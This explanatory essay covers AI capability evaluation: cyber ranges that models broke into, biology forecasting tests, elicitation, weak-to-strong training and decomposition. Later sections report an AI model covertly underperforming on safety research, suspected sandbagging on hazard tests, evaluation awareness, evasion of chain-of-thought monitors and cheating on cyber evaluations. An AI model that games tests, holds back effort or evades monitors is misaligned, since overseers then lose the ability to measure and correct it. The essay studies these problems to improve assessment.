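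Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 20 towns, including her own, on a round trip of less than 500 kilometres. Anyone can check a route she proposes by adding up 20 distances. Finding such a route is much harder, because there are about 60 million billion possible round trips and most of them may be too long. Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in NP, even if finding one might take impossibly long.

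The advantage applies only to positive answers. If the driver reports that no route is short enough, she can't prove it with a list of 20 distances, so the checker has to trust her or search for a route himself. Similarly, a lower bound on a model's capability is easier to check than an upper bound.

Assessors can use real outcomes to score a model on tasks harder than any they could do themselves, because they only need to state a goal and detect when the model reaches it. They don't need to know the answer already, as someone must for an ordinary exam question. Detection must be reliable, and the model must be very unlikely to succeed by luck. Both conditions are easiest to meet in computer security.

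### Breaking into a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI has described its ranges as sequences of weaknesses arranged by experts, so the builders know at least one way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, into which AISI did not deliberately build a route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

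Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The models had to obtain the password hash of an administrator account in the research part of the network. They received this objective but no hints.

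A password hash is a fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a password. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that a run counted as a success only if the model supplied the correct hash. A program can check the model's answer by comparing two strings. A hash of this type has more than 10³⁸ possible values, so a model could not guess the right one.

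GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 78% under these conditions. AISI had misjudged how long models would keep failing its test, but this did not affect the score.

An outcome-scored test can still measure improvement after models begin to pass it every time, if it also records time and cost. Both Astra models scored 100%, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the saving may come from OpenAI's prices, which Infobae reports are 20% lower for the newer model. Even with a 20% price cut, GPT-6 Astra's median run would have cost about $343, about twice as much as its successor's.

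Outcome scoring also gives credit for methods that the test-writers did not foresee. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known software flaws, and OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the material. The company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, the model found two other flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. A grader who compared its work with a prepared solution might have marked it wrong, but outcome scoring gave it credit because the attack worked.

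The small number of flaws limits how finely such a test can rank models. If OpenAI used the same 20 flaws in November, each one accounted for five percentage points of the score. GPT-6.2 Astra's 22-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would then represent more than four flaws. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model released with GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 50.5%, which would put it less than one flaw behind.

### What a successful attack proves

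A success on a cyber range gives a lower bound on a model's capability under the conditions of that range. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to respond to the attack. AISI had to turn off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and it deliberately switched off the models' own safeguards. AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise".

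The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold in such a network, but not whether they could have gained the foothold or avoided a watchful security team. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

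Assessors can narrow this gap by adding the missing conditions. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and weakly defended AISI range. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI concluded the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, vulnerable networks, but AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Zero Energy added some of the missing defences. AISI plans to run the next version from one starting position outside the network and one inside.

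The final check only compares strings, so a stolen answer passes as easily as an earned one. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to look at what the model did, and the records are long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If only one in a hundred were new text, the record of a single run would be about as long as *War and Peace*. Anyone can see whether an attack succeeded, but judging whether it succeeded through the skill under test may take a great deal of expertise, particularly when the method is new to the people reading the record.

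### What an unsolved challenge proves

None of the models that Irregular tested could break into a fully protected target, and Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. These failures are as certain as AISI's successes, since the target systems recorded them, but they are much harder to explain. The model may lack the ability, the target may have had no weakness that anyone could reach, or the model may have needed more time or better tools. AISI has found that the capability it measures changes when it raises the limit on a model's computing.

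A model may fail to find an attack route because none exists. Test-builders can rule out this explanation by planting one. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds that a model is a highly capable attacker. She thinks such an attacker would find an existing route 90% of the time, and that a less capable one would never find it. If a route was planted and the model fails, her estimate that it is highly capable drops to 9%. If none was planted and she thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists, the same failure lowers her estimate to 35%.

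Planting a route also has a drawback. Builders can set problems that they could not solve themselves, because hiding a weakness is easier than finding one, but they can hide only the kinds of weakness they know about. A range without a planted route avoids this limit, but a model's failure there is weaker evidence because there may be no way in. For Zero Energy, this uncertainty was partly resolved once a model solved it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could at first have meant that the network had no way in. The two Astra models showed that there was one, so those failures now count as evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, at least with the tools and computing it had.

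Rare successes are another reason for caution. A model that breaks into a target in 3% of attempts has a 74% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker who uses it for 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, which a criminal group could easily afford.

### Predicting experiments

A biological experiment can provide the same kind of check if the assessors know its result and the model cannot have seen it. According to the description that Turner quotes, OpenAI's Bio-Probe uses 21 such results, collected from seven academics who had done the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared the findings publicly. In each trial, the model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and it estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI wants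 to find out whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test.

A common way to score such estimates is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned, and *o* is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Over many questions, a forecaster gets the lowest average score by stating the probability she really believes.

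Scoring a model's predictions against experimental results doesn't require anyone to judge its reasoning. A scientist who was surprised by her own result can still use it to score a model that predicted it, so the test can detect better judgement than hers. The highest score a model can reliably reach is limited by how repeatable the experiments are. If repeating an experiment would give the same result only nine times out of ten, no forecaster can reliably predict more than 90% of such results, however capable it is.

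Twenty-one results are too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely. If a model predicted 15 of them correctly, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%. Running it many times on the same questions would average out variation in its answers but would add no new experiments. The true range is even wider because the results come from only seven people, about three each, and results from the same laboratory may depend on the same facts.

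A score also needs a baseline. If 15 of the 21 hypotheses were right, a model that answered "supported" every time would get 15 as well. The most useful comparison would be with specialists from other laboratories who forecast the same results. A model that did clearly better than those specialists on a much larger set would show ability above their level, without anyone having to read its explanations.

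Such a test soon stops being useful, because academics publish their results and later models may be trained on them. To compare models released a year apart, OpenAI would need a steady supply of unpublished work and would have to show that the new questions were about as hard as the old ones.

### Scoring an invention

In OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent, program and use new prediction methods for tasks in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. The test measures how accurately each method predicts results that the model did not have while developing it, and grades the method's novelty separately. OpenAI reasons, in a passage Turner also quotes, that a model with enough scientific creativity might open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.

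Grading novelty depends more on the assessor than grading accuracy does. An assessor can grade accuracy by comparing predictions with measurements, even without understanding the method behind the predictions. No instrument measures novelty, so the assessor has to judge it. They may praise an idea that already exists in an obscure paper, or miss an original one because the model described it in familiar terms. A procedure such as debate between models might help them judge novelty.

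Accuracy can sometimes replace part of the novelty grade. If a model's method predicts the hidden results better than every published method, given the same data and computing, it probably contains something the published methods lack, even if the grader can't identify it. Poor accuracy doesn't show that a method lacks novelty, because an entirely new method can work badly.

Unlike the exercise with the two pandemic experts, EUREKA-Bench gives the model a precise goal, and the model can test many versions of a method on a computer. Success would therefore set a lower bound on how inventive the model is when it gets quick feedback, but would not show how inventive it is without such feedback.

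Researchers can run computer tests cheaply and in large numbers, but a good result may not hold in the laboratory. OpenAI wrote that computer-based tests of protein-specialised models, such as its earlier GPT-4b micro, are "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether a higher score makes a model more useful in the real world. The alternative is to make what the model designed and measure it.

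### Making and measuring a harmless product

OpenAI's protein-design study with its GPT-6 models followed this approach. The aim was to design small proteins that bind to chosen target proteins, a common goal in drug research. In laboratory tests, 35 of the 322 designs (11%) bound to their targets. Experts can't reliably tell from a description whether a new protein will bind, but a laboratory instrument can measure whether it does, even if no human could have designed the protein.

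Specialised protein models helped with the sequences and the choice of candidates, so the 35 successes are a lower bound on what those models, the GPT-6 models and the researchers can do together. This bound is still useful because anyone with the same specialised models could use the same combination.

To measure how much the GPT-6 models contribute, researchers have to compare the full process with one that replaces them with something simpler. The comparison needs many designs. Even with 322 designs per process, a result of 35 binders with the GPT-6 models and 25 without them would be weak evidence that the models helped, because two equally good processes would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

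The 287 designs that did not bind are harder to interpret. A design may have been wrong, the laboratory may have failed to produce a sound protein from it, or the specialised models may have discarded better candidates and kept this one. A low success rate also matters less to someone who needs only a few working designs. A drug company with 35 working proteins can study the best few and ignore the rest, and anyone who needed only one could do the same.

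### From a harmless test to the hazard

A protein that binds shows that the process can design binding proteins, but not that a model can design something dangerous, because a hazardous product would need several properties at once and binding is only one. Assessors use the term "proxy" for a harmless task that stands in for a hazardous one. A proxy can mislead them because a model may pass it but fail the harder real task, or fail it but complete the real task by a method the proxy did not allow.

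Scientists normally find out whether one test predicts another by running both. Here they cannot safely run the second, so they look for indirect support. They might find that each new model does better on both the proxy and written questions closer to the hazard. That is weak evidence that the two depend on the same skill, since newer models improve at almost everything, including law and French.

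A pair of models that differ mainly in one kind of training gives a better comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (April 2026) presented the first of a series of models for biology and drug discovery. A later one, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training. OpenAI reports that it does better than GPT-5.5 in biology, often with fewer tokens, and about the same in other fields. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should therefore beat GPT-5.5 on a proxy that measures biological skill. If both models score the same, the proxy may mostly measure general reasoning. The pair also shows that a general model's score is not an upper bound, since more training on the subject raised it in this case.

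Assessors can also check most of the steps between an inexpensive test and the hazard. They can measure whether models that predict experiments well on Bio-Probe also choose better experiments in a real laboratory, and whether success in a simulated laboratory carries over to work with real equipment and harmless organisms. Only the last step, from harmless organisms to dangerous ones, would still depend on specialists' judgement.

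Cybersecurity has no such final step, because assessors can attempt the hazardous act itself on a network they own. A successful test also helps defenders. The previously unknown flaws that GPT-6.2 Astra found for Irregular are going through responsible disclosure, in which software makers learn of a flaw privately and can fix it before it becomes public. If a model proposed a real biological threat, its assessors would have to keep the information secret and could not safely check it.

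In both fields, people still have to choose which outcomes to look for. Zero Energy's designers did not have to imagine the route into their network, but they did choose a password hash as the target, and a model able to cause some other kind of damage would have received no credit for it. Assessors can make a goal broader so that it depends less on their imagination, for instance by rewarding a model for any unauthorised change to the network. But someone still has to define what counts as an unauthorised change so that a program can recognise it.

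## How can an assessor know that a low score shows the model's best?

Suppose a model attempts a task 60 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 5%, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds in at most about one attempt in twenty. A 5% success rate still offers little protection against a persistent user, who would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

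Ruling out success by such a user takes far more testing. To be 95% confident that a user making 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, an assessor needs to see about 5,840 runs without a success, or roughly 58 runs for each attempt the user might make. Those runs would cost almost $1 million for a single task at $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy range.

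Even this bound holds only for the prompts and tools that the assessor tried. If her software cuts off the last line of the instructions in every run, she learns little more from 60 failures than from one. She could spread the 60 attempts over six different set-ups, but ten failures in one set-up are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26% there. Failures in those six also put no limit on the success rate in a set-up she didn't try. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory flaws from 5% by giving it better tools. A thousand more runs with the old tools would only have given a more precise estimate of the original score.

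### Finding a better set-up

In 2024, METR published example guidelines for elicitation. They are meant to help an assessor estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement by its users, or by someone who stole it, without having to make all those improvements first.

Assessors experiment on one set of tasks and keep another for the final score. They give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold they have. The model must at least be able to reason step by step, run commands on a computer and manage tasks too long to fit in its working memory.

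The assessors then read the records of failed runs and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small change would remove it on almost any task, as when a bug garbles the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. A "tradeoff" is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others. For example, a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of computing might finish if the assessors told it to hurry, but then make careless mistakes on other tasks.

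Assessors work on the practice tasks until they have removed the spurious failures and dealt with the main causes of the rest. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important causes. On the final tasks they may still repair spurious failures, or count those runs as successes, but they leave real failures as they are. They explain in a report why each run fell short and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR suggests checking this declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve the results. It described its recommendations as informed guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

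Outside assessors may have little time for repeated rounds of this work. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with OpenAI's filtering of biological content switched off. It found that the model performed strongly on extended tasks, where tools and scaffolds matter most, but the evidence for this was less conclusive than the evidence from written questions.

A model can still refuse questions itself after a filter is switched off. OpenAI has counted refusals in its own biology tests as successes, which gives the highest score the model could have earned by answering those questions, while SecureBio leaves refused questions out. Neither method corrects for questions the model got wrong but could have answered correctly.

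### Why elicitation weakens above the assessor's level

Part of METR's procedure works even when the model knows more than the assessors, because METR defines a spurious failure in the model's behaviour as one that an attentive person could spot and correct without expertise in the subject. Real failures are harder to explain, because somebody has to find the step where the model went wrong, and specialists may be unable to do that if the method is new to them. METR also treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a warning sign of poor elicitation, which helps only if the assessors can rank the tasks by difficulty.

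Further training can improve a model without anyone having to explain its failures, but it needs either demonstrations to copy or a score to improve. Demonstrations by specialists teach the model to work as specialists do. When the score can't safely come from real outcomes, as in the most hazardous biological tasks, specialists have to assign it, and training then rewards whatever convinces them. An assessor therefore can't provide good demonstrations or a reliable score for work above her level. She can only offer flawed guidance and hope that the model learns to do better than she can.

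### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested that hope at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, which made it a mediocre supervisor, and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers and took its accuracy as the ceiling, meaning everything the larger model could do on the task. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

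performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 0.6 of the gap. A result of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a result of 1 means that training on flawed labels brought out as much ability as training on correct ones.

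Students beat their supervisors on almost every task, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed its training to reinforce its confidence in its own answers, even where they disagreed with the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

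Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outdo its teacher because it already knows much of what it needs from its original training, so the labels have to bring out that knowledge rather than supply it. Students were also poor at copying their teachers' mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them. But when the gap between student and teacher was large, longer training often made students worse, as they began to fit the errors in the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against the correct answers.

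The chess results are the most troubling for assessing a series of improving models. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and their own ceiling when predicting the best move in a puzzle. Suppose a supervisor stays at 60% while the student's ceiling rises from 80% to 95%, and the share recovered falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The student's accuracy drops from 72% to 67%, so the assessor records a decline even though the newer model is more capable. In the study, accuracy mostly levelled off rather than falling this sharply. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, reduced the problem in chess, but it helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with reply preferences.

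An assessor using this method on a hazardous capability would not know how much of the gap she had recovered, because measuring the ceiling requires correct answers she lacks. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such answers for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. A slow panel of specialists might establish on a small sample that the supervisor scores 60% and the student 72%. If the student has recovered 60% of the gap, the model's ceiling is 80%. If it has recovered 40%, the ceiling is 90%, and if it has recovered 30%, the model could answer everything correctly. The assessor would have to estimate the share recovered from a field where answers exist, and that estimate would be unreliable because the share ranges from about 10% to 80% between tasks.

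The real problem may also be harder than the experiment. GPT-4 was trained on text by people who could do the tasks, so the abilities the researchers were looking for were well represented in its training. An ability beyond any human's might be harder to draw out. A future model might also imitate human judgements, including mistakes, more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives bounds on the student's errors and finds that the main limits come from the supervisor and from what the training rewards. The supervisor needs to be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For tasks that involve predicting quantities, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student can outperform its supervisor by at least as much as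 the two disagree. An assessor can measure this disagreement without having the correct answers, so the result would be useful if she could show that the assumptions held for her task. If she can't, a student that disagrees with her may be wrong.

### Doing without the teacher

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the flawed labels altogether and trained models on labels that the models generated for themselves. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a handful of random labels on statements such as "this solution is correct". It then adds and revises labels in search of a set with a high score on

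U = α·P − I

Here *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, *I* counts logical contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between them. Labelling two different answers to the same sum as true, for example, is a contradiction. Labels that follow a single idea the model already has, such as mathematical correctness, are easy to predict from one another, so the model learns from its own most coherent reading of the task.

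On a test of common misconceptions, models trained this way scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for models trained on correct answers. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the scores were 77.0% and 78.1%. The researchers also tested the method on judging which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which models far outperform people. Five human annotators averaged 60%, while the method reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. A model given the humans' labels as examples did much worse, so an assessor who had relied on human guidance would have underestimated the model.

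The researchers knew this because they could check the results against the genders the bloggers had stated. Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The results were no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. The method can bring out only concepts that are already prominent, or "salient", in the model.

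In a hazard test, the concept most prominent in the model may not be the one the assessor wants. She may want the model to label laboratory plans by whether they would work, but it could label them by whether a trained biologist would approve of them. Those labels could be just as coherent, but they would be wrong in the cases where the model could judge a plan correctly and the biologist could not. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It describes the search for coherent labels as unsupervised but the training process as a whole as semi-supervised, because the search relies on what the model learned from its original data. The model has probably learned least about threats that nobody has written about.

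### Does the model try?

All these methods are less reliable if something in the model itself makes it score below its real ability. Assessors call this underperformance, or sandbagging, whether or not it is deliberate. They worry about it more as models get better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness that it was being tested about 13% of the time, for instance by telling its evaluators so, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. OpenAI compared its own models and found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as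 quoted by Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi. Awareness is also much higher than before in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Mowshowitz found evidence both for and against an effect on the results.

Recognising a test need not lower a score. Most people try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising artificial situations to see how that recognition affected the model's behaviour. Transformer reports that misaligned behaviour then increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. An assessor could try the same intervention on a capability test. A higher score would show that the model had underperformed and give a better lower bound on its ability. An unchanged or lower score would be inconclusive, because suppressing those patterns might also damage the ability being tested.

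The clearest evidence of reduced effort comes from GPT-6 Astra's work for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's account. Staff noticed that Astra made poor progress on some safety projects, and one project that had been stuck for days moved quickly after they switched to another model. OpenAI then wrote matched coding tasks and presented them as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

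Most of the gap remained after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra refused openly or recorded a decision to withhold help. It shrank substantially only after the company also removed every run in which the model's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse. Even if he is right, assessors of hazardous capabilities have reason to worry, because their tests ask for help that looks more dubious than most safety research does.

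### Did GPT-6.2 Astra hold back?

OpenAI and outside evaluators reached conflicting biological findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi suggested underperformance as the "best fit" explanation. He thought the model detected that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well, whether or not by conscious choice. He also saw signs of possible underperformance in its answers to SecureBio and in some work for AISI.

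The model's progress on other tests gives the suggestion some support. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer. It also set a new high on an index that includes interpreting real biological data. A model that improves at interpreting such data would not ordinarily score lower on biology tests. Its immediate predecessor had also put less than full effort into one kind of work.

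But the drop was small, and changes in a model's configuration can move such scores by a few points. Scores on the science benchmarks also depend on skill with tools over many steps, which may improve even if the knowledge tested by written questions does not. A stronger objection is that GPT-6.2 Astra improved greatly on Sequitur's simulated laboratory work and succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. A model that held back whenever it recognised a hazard test should have held back on those too, so any underperformance must have been selective.

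The virology score also limits how much the model can have withheld. On OpenAI's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra met roughly 40% fewer criteria with the safety description than without it. If GPT-6.2 Astra had underperformed by the same proportion on the Virology Capabilities Test, where it scored about 61%, it would have been capable of a nearly perfect score, which is much less plausible than a smaller loss.

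It is therefore reasonable to suspect that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed, but this has not been established. Assessors could test for underperformance with a matched-task experiment like OpenAI's. They would give the same variant of the model harmless biological problems of equal difficulty, presenting some as a hazard test and others as ordinary research. Different scores would show a loss of effort even if nobody knew the model's full ability. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model might treat both versions as tests, or hold back only when the biology itself looked dangerous.

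### How well does detection work?

Assessors can also look for underperformance in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this check failed in adversarial tests. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) similarly reports that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

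If that limit holds, monitoring gives more assurance about a long laboratory simulation than about a short written question. But the limit may not hold for long. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Monitors that watch only a model's actions have fared better, and according to Forkast, they worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. But these monitors have little to examine when a model answers a written question, because it does almost nothing else.

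A model that can underperform unnoticed may not do so. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it considers Astra the better aligned of the two. These results are evidence against a general habit of deception in Astra. However, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of the results, because a model may behave unusually well when it recognises that its honesty is being tested.

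The known rate of concealment in everyday use at OpenAI is low. According to the company's account in Mowshowitz, Astra's reasoning explicitly included a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI treats the 0.25% figure as a possible lower bound on underperformance, because its experiment also found reduced effort in runs where the reasoning included no such decision.

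Assessors can measure how well they recover hidden abilities by hiding one themselves. METR suggests trying the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Suppose the model scores 80% with the password and 30% without it, and a team that doesn't know the password brings it up to 70%. The team has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 0.8 of the gap. The password reveals the model's best score, which assessors normally don't know. But developers can lock only abilities they already know how to elicit, so the exercise is least informative about abilities that nobody has yet elicited.

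## Does breaking the question into smaller parts extend what assessors can judge?

Assessors of AI models can use decomposition to split a question that is too hard to judge into parts that people can judge. An accounting firm does something similar when it audits a large company, dividing the books among a team and combining the findings into one opinion. If an answer is too long or too broad for one assessor, several people or models can each check a piece of it. Assessors can also split the hazard itself when nobody can safely test the whole, by listing the steps an attacker must complete and testing the model on each one.

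### Splitting the judging

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer or check alone. In this method, called iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can delegate harder subquestions to the improved model, so the combined answers improve again.

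One of their examples is the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting ten years to see which works better is impractical, but a person can ask copies of the model to estimate building costs or forecast passenger numbers, and can split each of those questions further. The person still decides how to weigh cost against convenience. An assessor could divide up the checking of a model's plan for a long experiment in the same way. One checker would confirm that the quantities add up and another that each cited paper reports what the plan claims, so neither would need to be able to write the plan.

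Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks with exact answers. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to say where an item ends up after, say, 40 applications. That equals 20 applications followed by 20 more, so the question splits into two easier ones. The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting per task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a computer program did the splitting, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

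In its work on "factored cognition", the research organisation Ought tested whether a group of people can do complex thinking if each member sees only a small part of the problem. In an experiment published in early 2020, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Film reviews are not a specialist subject, so these problems probably came from seeing each step in isolation.

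Breaking a question into parts has worked better when someone already knows how to divide it. EleutherAI, an open research group, used decomposition to get GPT-3 to do arithmetic tasks it otherwise could not, and schoolchildren learn the rules for breaking up a long multiplication. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in which people took turns working on the same problem. One useful step was writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the full problem. But someone first had to see that the problem needed such a test, and an assessor may be unable to see which parts matter in a question above her level.

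Test-writers can split a task in advance when they know what good work looks like. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), AI agents try to replicate published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The benchmark divides 39 replications into 3,128 checkpoints, about 80 each, and a grader can decide each checkpoint without judging the whole replication. Researchers replicate studies often enough to know what to look for, but a fixed list of checkpoints can still penalise a sound method they did not expect.

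### Putting the parts back together

Even in the toy tasks, accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because one answer depended on several others. The loss can become large over many levels. If an assessor splits a question into three parts, then splits each part into three again, and so on for five levels, she ends up with 243 small questions. If checkers answer each one correctly 99% of the time and the verdict needs every answer to be right, the verdict is sound only 9% of the time. Having three checkers vote on each small question raises that to 93%, if their errors are unrelated.

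Some faults do not lie in any single part. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported thruster data in imperial units and another read them as metric. Checking either program's arithmetic would not have revealed the mismatch. An assessor can add questions about how the parts fit together, but 243 parts form 29,403 pairs, and a fault may involve more than two parts. A long argument can also be wrong even when no checker can locate the flaw, and debates between models have the same problem.

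Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Their method discards the split after training, so the model can solve the whole problem in its own way. This is an advantage in training but a disadvantage for an assessor, because the steps she could check may have little to do with how the trained model reaches its answers.

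### Specialists who can only rule things out

A question such as "what is wrong with this patient?" is hard to split because the symptoms make sense only together. But a cardiologist who can't name the disease may still be sure that it isn't a disease of the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a method based on this, in which a specialist only has to say whether the answer lies in her own field.

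Suppose each question has K options, and each option belongs to a different specialist. The assessor picks one option at random and asks its specialist whether it is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the assessor has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the assessor has only ruled out one wrong option, which is much less informative. With enough of these exclusions, she can still estimate the model's accuracy, A.

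The model chooses a wrong option on a share 1 − A of the questions. The excluded option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so it matches the model's wrong choice one time in K − 1. The rate *r* at which the model picks an excluded option is therefore

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

If each question has four options and a model picks the excluded option 10% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Assessors can make this estimate without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

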